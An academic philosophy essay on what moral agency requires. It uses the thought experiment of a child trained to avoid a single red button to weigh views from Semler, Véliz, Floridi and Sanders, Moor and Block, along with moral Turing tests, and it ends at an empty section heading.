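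Semler argues for the distinction with the case of Kanav, who steals his coworker's dog because someone forces him to. We excuse Kanav but still say the theft was wrong. Since an act can be wrong without the agent being responsible for it, she infers that there could be beings whose acts are sometimes wrong but who are never responsible for them.

This is another inference from an act to a kind of being, and it needs support too. A critic could say that Kanav's theft counts as wrong only because he is generally a responsible person who has an excuse this time. Semler replies that it would be strange if he needed the more sophisticated capacity to do something that doesn't use it. The reply is reasonable, but her examples that concern a whole being rather than a single act are more convincing. Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment. He unintentionally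 kills animals and eventually a person, and he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. It seems harsh to blame him, but also odd to say that his actions can't be morally assessed.

When a girl punches her classmate, adults tell her that she mustn't do it, but they also say among themselves that the punch was wrong, when she isn't there to learn from it. This counts against the view that we call such acts wrong only for the sake of moral education.

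Step 2 describes something close to Semler's responsible moral agent. If "moral agent" also covered the deontic type, step 2 would be too demanding, because Lennie may have moral concepts without much ability to act on moral reasons. The red-button child is not even a deontic moral agent, since she has no moral concepts. Semler reaches the same verdict about a toddler who shares his toys only because it gets him more playtime, and who would refuse to share if that got him more.

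### Giving the child one thing at a time

The red-button child does not know about the injury, has no concern for the person who would be hurt, and has no concept of wrong. Because she lacks all of these at once, her case can show that conformity is not enough for moral agency, but not which of the missing things a moral agent needs. To learn more, we have to add them one at a time. In each version below, she still keeps away from the button.

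Suppose first that the adults tell her pressing the button would burn a man in the next room. She understands and believes them but does not care, and she goes on avoiding the button out of aversion. Her lack of concern does not by itself disqualify her, because plenty of callous adults are moral agents. Whether she is a moral agent depends on whether she can see the burn as a reason not to press the button, even if that reason does not move her.

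A similar question arises about psychopaths, who can reason well and talk about right and wrong but show little remorse or sympathy. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for being the way they are. Semler tentatively classes them as deontic moral agents. They have enough moral concepts for their acts to be wrong, but they do not see other people's suffering as a reason to act differently.

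Semler also describes a rival view, on which psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but choose not to act on them, or lack the motivation to do so. They would then be moral agents, but bad ones. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, psychopaths lack receptivity on the first view, while on the rival view they fail to react to reasons they recognise. On List's definition, whether they are moral agents depends largely on whether they make moral judgements of their own or only report other people's. The evidence does not settle the matter. Semler notes that there are few studies, that few of those include clinical psychopaths, and that the findings often conflict. Researchers also don't know whether the participants believe the moral judgements they report.

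The indifferent child could fit either description. If a vivid enough account of the burn would make her see a reason to spare the man, she is closer to a callous adult than to the original child. If no account would mean anything to her, knowing about the injury has not made her any more able to see such a reason.

Now suppose the child knows what the button does and cares about the man. She doesn't press it because she cannot bear the thought of him being burned. But she has no concept of wrong, so she would not understand if someone accused her of doing wrong.

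This child resembles some animals that help others. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Nicolas Delon, *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2024) describes a dog that dodges traffic on a Chilean highway to drag an injured dog to safety. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks such an animal can act for a moral reason. The dog cannot think "this creature's distress is bad", but its emotion is appropriate only if that claim is true. Rowlands calls such an emotion "morally laden". In his terms, a being that is reliably sensitive to what is good or bad in a situation is a moral subject. To be a moral agent, it must also understand what it is doing, the likely results, and how to evaluate them. Since understanding comes in degrees, Rowlands allows that an animal could be a moral agent to some tiny extent, but if he had to answer yes or no, he would say no.

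On Rowlands's view, the compassionate child is a moral subject. She understands what the button does but cannot evaluate it morally, so she is probably not a moral agent. If he is right, a being can act for a moral reason without being responsible for what it does.

Delon doubts that this middle category is stable. He tests it against quality-of-will theories, which hold that someone is responsible for an act when it expresses good will, ill will or indifference. On versions like Arpaly's, Huck shows good will because he responds to what makes helping Jim right. But if the Chilean dog responds to the other dog's distress as a moral reason, it seems to have good will too. So either the dog is responsible and Rowlands's distinction fails, or the dog's motive is less moral than Rowlands claims.

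Arpaly chooses the second option. She thinks that a dog's mind cannot track things like respect for persons, so even if the dog acts for reasons, they are not moral ones. The philosopher Asia Ferrin chooses the first. She argues that empathy is enough for acting on moral reasons and that apes, elephants and cetaceans have it to varying degrees.

Ferrin's option may commit us to blaming animals as well as praising them. Delon mentions Grace, an elephant that tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and was distressed when she could not. If Grace deserves praise, orcas that torment baby seals may deserve blame, and most people would be reluctant to blame an orca. Some philosophers reply that only blame requires the ability to do otherwise. Delon points out that Rowlands cannot use this reply because Rowlands rejects control as a condition of moral evaluation.

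Rowlands also defends the middle category with a human case. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered a small child. Rowlands says they were too young to be responsible, but that it would be absurd to deny their motives were evil. Delon answers that a court convicted them, so they are not a clear example of people who bear no responsibility. He adds that we have a special reason to evaluate children's motives, because doing so helps them become responsible adults. That reason applies to the compassionate child, whose parents can build on her concern, but not to dogs.

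Delon settles on a compromise based on Watson's distinction between seeing courage or cruelty in what someone does and demanding that she answer to us for it. The compassionate child could then be kind without being accountable. Watson himself does not think that even the first kind of appraisal applies to animals. On List's and Semler's definitions, the compassionate child is not a moral agent of any type, because she makes no moral judgements and has no moral concepts. It is less clear whether she meets step 2. She responds to suffering, which is one important moral reason, but the answer depends partly on how wide a range of reasons the step requires.

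In the last version, the child wants to be good and believes her parents when they tell her, without saying why, that pressing the button is wrong. She has a concept of wrong but relies on her parents to apply it. She would deserve credit for obeying under Sliwa's conditions, but whether she is a moral agent is a separate question.

Semler could count this child as a deontic moral agent, who would be doing wrong if she pressed the button out of spite. The child also seems to satisfy List's definition, if accepting her parents' verdict counts as making a judgement. But her conduct depends on what her parents say, so if they told her that pressing the button was right, she would press it no matter who got hurt.

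The child also lacks moral understanding, at least about the button. Semler uses Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. Such a person can also infer that the act is wrong from the facts that make it so, and draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case. The obedient child cannot explain why pressing the button is wrong, because nobody has told her what it does.

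A child who obeys her parents without knowing their reasons may still be able to understand those reasons when she hears them. Adults often accept moral guidance without knowing the reasons for it. A new nurse may follow her hospital's rules on consent before anyone has explained them, but she is still a moral agent because she can ask why the rules exist and understand the answer. If the child could do the same, her obedience would not be evidence that she isn't a moral agent. But if "because it would burn him" meant nothing to her, she would understand "wrong" as little more than a name for what her parents forbid.

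### The dispute over consciousness

The red-button child is conscious, since treats please her and scoldings upset her. Her case therefore cannot show whether a moral agent has to be conscious, a question on which philosophers disagree sharply.

Véliz argues that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning at least able to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines a "moral zombie", a being that behaves exactly like a human but feels nothing. If it steps on your foot and you tell it that this hurts, it moves. Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain. She thinks values could only be items on a list for such a being, perhaps with numbers for their weights. Since nothing matters to it, it cannot act for moral reasons. Véliz does not require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but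 only if they have some idea of what pain is like.

In reply, Semler goes through the abilities that moral agency requires and argues that none depends on feeling. A being without consciousness could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It would not know what pain feels like, but Semler sees no reason why it would need to. We do not know what it is like to be an octopus either, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. She imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She does not see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible.

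The octopus example is weaker than it looks, because everyone who understands that an octopus's suffering matters has felt pain of their own. Semler concedes that the people in her examples are all conscious and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She calls this part of her argument somewhat speculative, but claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof to her opponents. Véliz's example of the stepped-on foot does not settle the matter either, because it persuades only readers who already think that a being must have felt pain to treat pain as a reason, which Semler denies.

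Gudmunsen argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people can competently identify moral agents without knowing which beings are conscious. He restricts the argument to non-humans to answer the objection that we do know other people are conscious. He thinks this restriction also answers the objection that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check, but that is doubtful. People could competently identify gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, even though having the right atomic number was always a condition of being gold.

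Véliz holds that sentience is necessary for moral agency but accepts that it may not be sufficient, since psychopaths are sentient. The case of the red-button child supports the second point, because she feels pleasure and pain but cannot recognise a moral reason. To test whether sentience is necessary, we would need a being that feels nothing but can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Semler thinks such a being is possible, whereas Véliz thinks the description is incoherent.

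## The view that right behaviour is enough

Semler and Véliz disagree about whether a moral agent must be able to feel, but both think it must be able to act for moral reasons. Some philosophers and machine ethicists require neither. If outward behaviour can be enough for moral agency, step 2 is false, and the red-button child may be a moral agent.

### Obeying a rule and matching it

Haksar's encyclopaedia entry offers three readings of the idea that moral agents are those we expect to meet the demands of morality. Arvan (2022) quotes the passage in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*. On the weakest reading, a being needs only the capacity to conform to some of morality's external requirements. Anyone who can obey laws such as "Murder is wrong" is then a moral agent, even if he obeys only from fear of punishment and could never act for the sake of a moral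 consideration. In *Agents versus recipients* (1998), Haksar mentions that a weak sense of "moral agent" might cover robots and corporations.

The passage doesn't distinguish between having been taught to keep a moral rule and obeying it as a rule. The red-button child meets only the first test, because scoldings taught her to keep the rule. A pickpocket who gives up stealing because he is afraid of prison has no moral motive, but he does obey a moral rule as a rule. He knows there is a rule against taking other people's things, and he can apply it to a purse, a phone or a gadget invented after he learned it. The child has never come across a rule against injuring people. At most she obeys the instruction to leave the red button alone, and by now she hardly needs to, because she doesn't want to touch it.

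If a moral agent must be able to obey moral laws, the child fails even on the weakest reading of that requirement, because she cannot recognise a moral rule as a rule. If behaviour that conforms to those laws is enough, she qualifies, but so does a goldfish, which has never stolen anything or broken a promise. Requiring some grasp of the rules would exclude the goldfish, but it would also exclude the child.

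The pickpocket is a harder case for step 2 than the child. Suppose he cannot see anyone's loss as a reason, and only the penalty deters him. He still counts as a moral agent on Haksar's weakest reading, and a court would convict him, but he does not meet step 2. The red-button case cannot settle whether he is a moral agent because, unlike the child, he understands the rules. Excluding him therefore depends on the fairness argument that we should not hold a being to demands it cannot understand as moral demands.

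On Haksar's intermediate reading, a moral agent must have altruistic impulses, so the compassionate child, who cannot bear the thought of the man being burned, qualifies and the red-button child does not. On the strongest reading, which Haksar calls Kantian, a moral agent must also be able to rise above her feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The inner life and the Kantian view* (1998) gives the example of relatives who rescue you from a burning house out of affection. Kantians say that the relatives do not exercise their moral agency in this rescue, although they may have exercised it earlier if they cultivated their affection from a sense of duty.

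The same article reports Wittgenstein's view that the philosopher G. E. Moore's innocence was perhaps lovable, but that Moore deserved no moral credit for it because he had never had to fight for it. The red-button child has not fought for her innocence either, because her training took the temptation away. On the Kantian view, heredity, environment and free will together produce what people do, and people are responsible only for what their free will contributes. The child's aversion comes from her environment, so on this view she is not responsible for it.

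Critics find the Kantian view incoherent. They say that either factors outside our control determine our characters, or a break in the chain of causes makes our acts partly chance, and that neither looks like freedom. Step 2 does not depend on this dispute, because a person could have the ability it requires whether or not her choices have earlier causes.

### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) made the best-known attempt to do without moral reasons, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. According to *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), they worried that ethicists had argued at length about which beings we owe consideration to, but much less about which beings can act morally, so individual people ended up carrying more and more responsibility. Others had proposed counting governments and corporations as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders thought this was still too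 centred on human beings, and wanted to include artificial agents as well.

They start from how we describe things. A passenger who describes a lift mentions the call buttons, the doors and the floor number, while an engineer mentions motor currents and lines of code. Each choice of observable features is a "level of abstraction", and Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it. At a given level, they look for three properties:

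- Interactivity: the thing changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive but follows one fixed rule. To its opponent, a program that learns to play draughts has all three properties, because it seems to change how it plays after each defeat. Its programmer can see that the learning procedure never changes, so at her level of abstraction the program may not be adaptable.

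On this view, an agent is a moral agent if it can perform morally qualifiable actions. Fabio Fossa, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), quotes a definition on which an action is morally qualifiable if and only if it "can cause moral good and evil". To evaluate the agent, we set a threshold on the features we observe. Let *h(a)* be the harm that an action *a* causes and *t* the threshold. The agent is morally good if *h(a)* ≤ *t* for every action it performs, and morally evil otherwise. For a hospital pump, we might measure harm by the hourly dose and set the threshold at the highest safe dose.

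None of this involves beliefs, feelings or free will. Floridi and Sanders call the result "mind-less morality" and separate it from responsibility. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains that a system with the three properties can learn its own way of operating from experience, and that Floridi and Sanders think people could hold such a system accountable for what it does. We could say that a trading program ought not to have sold, trace the loss to it and switch it off, without thinking that it deserves blame. Pellegrino and Garasic call this separation a "hasty surrender", because Floridi gives up on holding machines responsible without examining the theories of mind behind the claim that they can't be. The red-button child is a difficulty for both sides, since she has a mind and still isn't responsible.

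She meets all three criteria. She is interactive, because a scolding makes her draw back her hand. She is autonomous in the required sense, because she gets bored and wanders off without prompting. She is adaptable, because the lesson replaced one rule (see the button, reach for it) with another (see the button, walk past). So the narrow training in step 3 helps her meet the criteria even though it teaches her nothing about morality. Pressing the button could cause an injury, so what she does about it is morally qualifiable, and if we set the threshold at no injuries, she has never crossed it. On this account she is a moral agent, and a morally good one.

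Suppose an electrician secretly moves the wire to the light switch in the hall. The child's father turns on the light, and someone is injured. One of his actions has crossed the threshold, so he is morally evil by definition, even though ordinary care would not have led him to act differently. Floridi and Sanders can consistently answer that evil, as they use the word, does not imply responsibility, so nobody need blame him. But "evil" then means little more than "a source of harm", and a moral agent is something that can learn and can do good or harm. Anyone who accepts the red-button argument can agree that the child is a moral agent in that sense.

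The method of abstraction also allows for step 2. At a level that records only whether the child touches the button and whether anyone gets hurt, nobody could tell her apart from a child who understands the danger. If we add what each child does when she hears that the wire has moved, we can tell them apart. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents. Which level to use depends on the purpose. An inspector checking whether the house is safe can use the coarse level, but a parent deciding whether to blame a child needs the finer one.

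### Definitions made for machines

Researchers who build machines often want a definition they can test. Arvan quotes a survey of the field by Cervantes and colleagues (2020), which defines an artificial moral agent as software or a robot "capable of engaging in moral behavior or at least of avoiding immoral behavior". The behaviour need not be based on an ethical theory. A robot that steers around red buttons would meet the second half of this definition while knowing as little about injuries as the child does. Arvan uses "artificial moral agent" only as a term of art for the machines that interest the field, and leaves open whether any of them really are moral agents.

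In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor draws finer distinctions, beginning with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. He also imagines a date-comparing program with the millennium bug, which does good until the end of 1999 and harm afterwards, without any change to its code. The child would be much like that program if someone moved the wire to a button she likes to press.

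Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design. For example, a cash machine gives out the right amount of money, and a cockpit device warns the pilot that the ground is near. Moor says such agents have "designed reflexes". Explicit ethical agents can handle ethical information about many kinds of situation and find reasonable answers when principles conflict, so they act from ethics and not merely according to it. Full ethical agents, such as normal adults, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

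The child does not fit neatly into this scheme. She is conscious and acts on purpose, as full ethical agents do, but she cannot make the judgements that even an explicit ethical agent makes. Her behaviour at the button is closest to the cash machine's, except that she acquired her reflex by training. Moor uses the term "ethical agent" very broadly and would apply it even to the watch, but his line between implicit and explicit agents is close to the line around moral agents in step 2. He thinks that anyone who aimed only for implicit agents would be "content with too little".

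Moor does not think that an explicit ethical agent needs to be conscious. A chess computer plays well without consciousness, and he thinks that ethics, too, is a matter of getting the necessary information and processing it acceptably. His view is closer to Semler's than to Véliz's, but it still implies that right behaviour is not enough, because the processing must also be acceptable.

### Traits that do good

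A consequentialist can oppose step 2 without mentioning machines. Julia Driver counts a character trait as a virtue if it reliably produces good results. The child's aversion has prevented an injury every day since she acquired it, so it looks like a virtue. It seems odd to deny that a being with a virtue is a moral agent.

The child's aversion may be a virtue in this sense. One might object that it isn't reliable enough, since it would stop her from freeing someone from the stuck lift. But no such emergency arises in the original example, and every trait depends on its surroundings to some extent. Courage, for example, does a lot of harm in a gang of bank robbers.

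Even if a trait reliably does good, it takes a further argument to show that whoever has it can act for moral reasons. A guide dog's calmness in traffic reliably protects its owner, so a trainer has good reason to breed for it and reward it, but the trainer need not suppose that the dog knows right from wrong. Similarly, parents can use an account of which traits do good to decide what to encourage in a child, without settling whether the child can act for moral reasons.

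Followers of David Hume can argue more directly that the child deserves praise. In *Collectives and moral agency* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Haksar explains that on a Humean view people can earn moral praise by promoting social welfare, as long as their conduct reflects their character and is not accidental. The child's conduct is not accidental in this sense, because it comes from a settled disposition. If avoiding one object counts as part of someone's character, she seems to deserve praise.

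A Humean could deny that such a small habit is part of the child's character. He might also explain praise by its effects. Arvan describes "forward-looking" accounts of responsibility, on which people have enough control over their actions if praise and blame can encourage them to make morally good choices. Praise and scolding worked on the child, but they can also teach a spaniel to stay off the sofa. To exclude the spaniel, the account could require that praise and blame work by getting someone to see the reasons for a choice. That would also exclude the child, since seeing those reasons is the ability that step 2 requires.

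### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a version in which the conversation is about morality. In a comparative variant, the judge considers which of the two does better morally. Such tests are attractive because they need no theory of moral agency. People disagree about what goes on in a moral agent's mind, but they can all observe what it says and does.

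*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reports an experiment with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by the model without knowing the source of each. They rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked who had written each evaluation, the participants did significantly better than chance. The model therefore did well by the comparative standard but failed the original test, which requires it to be indistinguishable from a person. Being recognisable is hardly a moral fault, however, and an exceptionally patient person might fail the original test because of that patience. The experiment also measured readers' opinions of written evaluations and did not require anyone to act on one.

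The red-button child would quickly fail a moral Turing test. If the judge asked why she leaves the button alone, she would say that it's nasty or that people get cross. If he asked whether it would be all right to push her brother down the stairs, she would have no idea. An observer might take her for a moral agent after watching her walk past the button, but not after questioning her. The test is therefore much stricter than the view that a clean record is enough, although both rely only on behaviour.

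Critics answer that behaviour is only evidence of moral agency, just as a fever is only evidence of an infection. Someone could coach the child to recite excellent answers without understanding them, and a machine could in principle look up every answer in a stored table. The test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

A thought experiment from Semler helps to show what might matter besides behaviour. An alien called TJ comes to Earth, speaks English and gets on with people, and philosophers have to decide whether TJ is a moral agent. Semler asks whether it would make a difference if TJ's brain were made of gummy worms or were a tiny control room full of shrunken human beings. The gummy worms may not matter much, but the control room seems to matter more because the people inside would be the ones noticing injuries and deciding what to do. Their role would be roughly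 that of the adults in the red-button case.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's classification requires us to inspect a machine's internal reasoning, which is hopeless when the system is complex and opaque. They propose two conditions that an outsider can check. First, we must have a theory of which actions are ethical that partly predicts what the agent does, and does so better than any other theory we know. Second, we must be unable to guarantee that the agent will always choose an ethical action.

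The child fails the first condition because an ethical theory predicts her record no better than her aversion does, and predicts it less well once the wire moves. An observer who compares the two explanations can therefore exclude her as a moral agent without examining what goes on in her mind.

The second condition is harder to accept. Dyrkolbotn and his co-authors include it because they think an agent we can fully predict lacks autonomy. But some people are so gentle that their friends could guarantee they would never push a toddler down the stairs, and it would be strange if this certainty counted against them.

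A still broader behavioural view considers everything a being would do in every possible situation. Its defenders can ask what more there is to understanding moral reasons than responding correctly to every injury, promise and conflict of duties. Gudmunsen distinguishes "machine ethics functionalism", which requires only the right functions or behaviour, from a view on which the right functional states are states such as beliefs and intentions. He thinks defenders of the first view would do best to adopt the second. The red-button child is not a counterexample to either view, because her good behaviour concerns only one object. Her case refutes the much cruder view that never breaking a moral rule is enough to make someone a moral agent.

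### Whether the dispute is about a word

Perhaps the two sides use "moral agent" to mean different things. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) contrasts the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who tries to define moral agency in general, with Floridi and Sanders, who propose changing the current description. Fossa likewise treats their "agency" as a technical notion that readers should keep separate from the ordinary one. If the two sides do mean different things, step 2 describes one use of the term, Floridi and Sanders recommend another, and neither side has refuted the other.

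Much of this is right, as we can see by avoiding the term "moral agent". The conclusion about the child is then that a being can conform to every correct precept without being able to act for moral reasons. Floridi and Sanders have no reason to deny this. They add that such a being can still be a source of good and harm, which nobody should deny either. Any remaining disagreement must be about what we may do with such a being, or expect from it.

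Blame is the clearest case. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, not attempted murder, as Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say. Moor would similarly hold a faulty ethical robot causally responsible and then repair it. Ordinary people seem to draw a similar line. Arvan cites a 2021 study by Kneer and Stuart, which found that people tend to call the actions of simple AI systems wrong but tend to blame only systems that understand other minds.

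Using the term "moral agent" this widely can mislead. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats it as a comparatively uncontroversial conceptual point that anything subject to moral standards is accountable, or morally responsible, for its behaviour under them. A reader who accepts this and learns that a program is a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense will conclude that the program can be at fault, and perhaps that its makers are not. Floridi and Sanders's account does not support that conclusion.

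The weaker sense is still useful when the question is not what someone deserves. Haksar points out that people make moral demands on collectives, such as that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ought to do more for poorer countries. He thinks only parts of our moral system presuppose the Kantian sense, especially the part about what wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and adds that even God could not send the IMF to hell. Moral language is also useful with small children, who acquire moral feelings partly by joining in its use.

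Whether the adults can trust the child depends on the task. Her record is reason enough to rely on her to leave the button alone. They could not leave her in charge of a baby, even for ten minutes, because she would have to notice dangers that nobody has listed in advance, and calling her a moral agent would not make her better at that.

Moor adds that competence may not be enough to justify delegating a decision to a robot. You could reasonably prefer to choose your next meal yourself, even if a robot would choose it very well. But he thinks a robot might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than the people in charge did. A relief agency that agreed could judge the robot by its results without asking whether it was a moral agent, unless Semler is right that handing moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their outputs are reliable.

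## Why training on one button is too narrow

The adults can rely on the red-button child to leave one button alone, but they could not leave her in charge of a baby, because training in one aversion does not give a child the ability to recognise moral reasons (step 3). This is hard to see in the original case because she never encounters anything else that could go wrong. In a small model with more buttons, she can make mistakes.

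### Four kinds of button

Suppose the house has many buttons, some red and some blue. Pressing a button either injures someone or calls a doctor for someone who urgently needs one. The child ought to leave the harmful buttons alone and press the ones that call a doctor. She has learned only to avoid red, so she never presses a red button and presses blue ones at random, half the time. We can compare her with a second child, who knows what each button does and acts on that knowledge.

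| Button | Right response | Red-button child is right | Second child is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, injures someone | Leave it | 100% | 100% |
| Red, calls a doctor | Press it | 0% | 100% |
| Blue, injures someone | Leave it | 50% | 100% |
| Blue, calls a doctor | Press it | 50% | 100% |

We can measure a being's conformity as the probability that it responds rightly to a situation picked at random from a stated range. To calculate this probability, we multiply each kind of situation's share of the range by the chance that the being responds rightly to it, then add the results.

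If every button is red and injures someone, the red-button child's conformity is 100%. If the four kinds are equally common, it is (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4, or 50%, and she would do just as well by tossing a coin at every button. For the cases in between, let *p* be the share of buttons that are red and injure someone, and let the other three kinds divide the rest equally. Then:

conformity = *p* + (1 − *p*)/3 × (0 + ½ + ½) = *p* + (1 − *p*)/3

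When *p* is 0.97, this comes to 98%. An inspector who watched her at fifty randomly chosen buttons would have about a 36% chance of seeing no mistake.

How often she presses blue buttons doesn't affect this figure. If she presses them more often, she gets more of the doctor buttons right and more of the harmful ones wrong, and the two effects cancel out. A child too timid to press any button would also score 98%.

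The red-button child's score depends on which house she is in. Without changing at all, she could score 98% in one house, 50% in another, and zero on the red buttons in a house where they all call a doctor. But a person doesn't stop being a moral agent by moving to another house, so a high score over some convenient range of situations cannot be what makes someone a moral agent. Anyone who judges moral agency by good behaviour would have to count a much wider range of situations, and over a wide range this child does badly.

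On this model, her lessons were flawed because red and injury always went together in the original house, so every treat for avoiding injury was also a treat for avoiding red. The lessons gave her no reason to prefer one to the other, and red was the one she could see. If the adults had corrected her equally often at all four kinds of button, no habit based on colour would have earned her more than half the treats.

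### Swapping the feature and the cue

Changing one thing at a time is a better way to find out what the child responds to than counting right answers. First we keep the button red and change what it does, from injuring someone to calling a doctor. Injury is the right-making feature here, so a child who responds to it will now press the button. Then we keep the injury and change the colour from red to blue, and the same child will still leave the button alone.

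The red-button child shows the opposite pattern. Changing what the button does, with the colour fixed, doesn't affect how often she presses it. Changing the colour from red to blue, with the effect fixed, raises her rate of pressing from 0% to 50%. For the second child in the table, changing the effect from injury to doctor raises the rate from 0% to 100%, and changing the colour does nothing. None of these differences depends on *p*, so the test gives the same result in a house where the red-button child scores 98% as in one where she scores 50%.

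The test is fair only if someone tells the child about each change in words she can follow, because secret rewiring would mislead a careful adult too. Whoever tells her must also avoid giving her a new cue. If he frowns whenever he describes an injury, a child who avoids whatever makes adults frown will pass the test.

Passing is evidence that the injury, or something closely tied to it, affects what the child does, but it does not establish that she treats the injury as a moral reason. A boy who hates the sound of screaming would also pass, because he would avoid any button that makes someone scream, whatever its colour. We could identify him by using a button that injures someone in a soundproof room, and identify a child who only fears a scolding by letting her believe that nobody will find out. Each extra swap rules out one more explanation, but only if someone has already thought of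 it.

Failing the test does not prove that someone cannot recognise moral reasons, either. The wily man who refuses to act on moral reasons may deliberately press the buttons that cause injury. To find out whether he can recognise the reason he ignores, we would have to ask him what counts against pressing them, or see whether he hides what he has done.

Any test made of finitely many trials is also limited, because someone can pass it without having understood the rule. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man told to add two each time. He writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is going on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 was consistent with his having understood the instruction. McDowell thinks our confidence in one another is justified, but that it rests on shared human ways of finding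 things similar, funny or outrageous, and not on an inference to a hidden mechanism.

If he is right, we can learn a lot about an ordinary five-year-old from a few swaps, because we already share so much with her. We would learn less about a being if we had no reason to trust its sense of which things are alike.

### From ten buttons to a complete table

Perhaps the child's only problem is too little training. Suppose the adults add a yellow switch, a green lever and a brass bell pull, and continue until the child responds correctly to ten objects. They teach each one separately, with treats and scoldings, and never explain what any of them does.

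If the house contains *N* equally common objects, and the child has learned *n* of them and guesses at the rest, her conformity is *n*/*N* + ½(1 − *n*/*N*). In a house with a thousand objects, ten lessons bring her to 50.5%. Each further lesson adds 0.05 percentage points without making the next object any easier. A child who had realised that people get hurt could handle the eleventh object as soon as someone told her what it did.

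A real child would probably stop learning the lessons one by one before the adults reached a thousand. It is easier to remember what the objects have in common, so she would look for a pattern, and might notice that people get hurt. This is the best argument for broad training. But what she learns depends on how the lessons vary as well as how many there are. If all the harmful objects happen to hum, she may learn to avoid humming instead, a mistake similar to what machine learning researchers call goal misgeneralisation. She would learn more from four buttons that combine each of two colours with each of two effects than from a thousand objects that all hum.

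If she does notice the injuries, the long training has helped give her the ability that step 2 requires. But she has that ability because of what she now sees in the lessons, and a quicker child might have seen it after three lessons.

In the most extreme case in the series, the adults teach her the correct response to every situation she could meet. She then conforms to the moral rules 100% of the time. She also passes the swapping test, because the adults have taught her what to do when the red button calls a doctor.

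Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine of this kind. Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type within an hour in which at least one side talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each new sentence. The machine could keep up a conversation on any subject for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

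Block argues that a robot could work in the same way. If its sensory signals were rounded off finely enough, its behaviour would not change, and only finitely many sequences of signals would be possible in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence.

The child with the complete table is a moral version of this robot. The adults who filled in the table noticed the injuries, weighed the promises and decided which mattered more, and she just looks up what they decided. Block compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems like a genius until people find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

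Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reach a similar verdict about a robot floor cleaner whose makers can list every state of its surroundings and prove that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. They count it as only an implicit ethical agent because its behavior is guaranteed, whereas Block's reason is the source of the answers. They also don't think explicit ethical agency requires correct answers, since a person who is hopeless at arithmetic and always reaches the wrong answer may still be an explicit utilitarian, provided she is trying to apply utilitarian principles.

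An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred sentences, each chosen from 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful ones, so the table would have to store 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is. The same reply works against the claim that being a moral agent is just a matter of behaving rightly in a wide enough range of situations.

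The size of the table matters a great deal, though, when we judge a real child. Suppose only thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation are ever morally relevant, such as whether someone will be hurt and whether he has agreed to it. These facts combine into more than a billion situations, and at one lesson a second the adults would need 34 years to teach them all. If a seven-year-old copes well with thousands of situations that nobody has rehearsed with her, we can be sure she isn't using a table.

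So someone might propose that moral agency is right behaviour over a wide range, produced without a gigantic table. Block considers the matching proposal about intelligence and objects that it gives up the behavioural view, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks it would let in other unintelligent devices, such as one that behaves exactly as you do when you are doing philosophy because it calculates the path of every particle in your body. This example is less convincing than the table, because the calculation also follows whatever in your brain weighs one reason against another, and nothing in the table corresponds to that weighing.

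Breadth alone therefore does not make a being a moral agent. In a being with an ordinary memory, though, breadth is good evidence that it can do more than recall stored answers. Step 3 is safest when the training is as narrow as in the original case.

### Why a list of cues runs out

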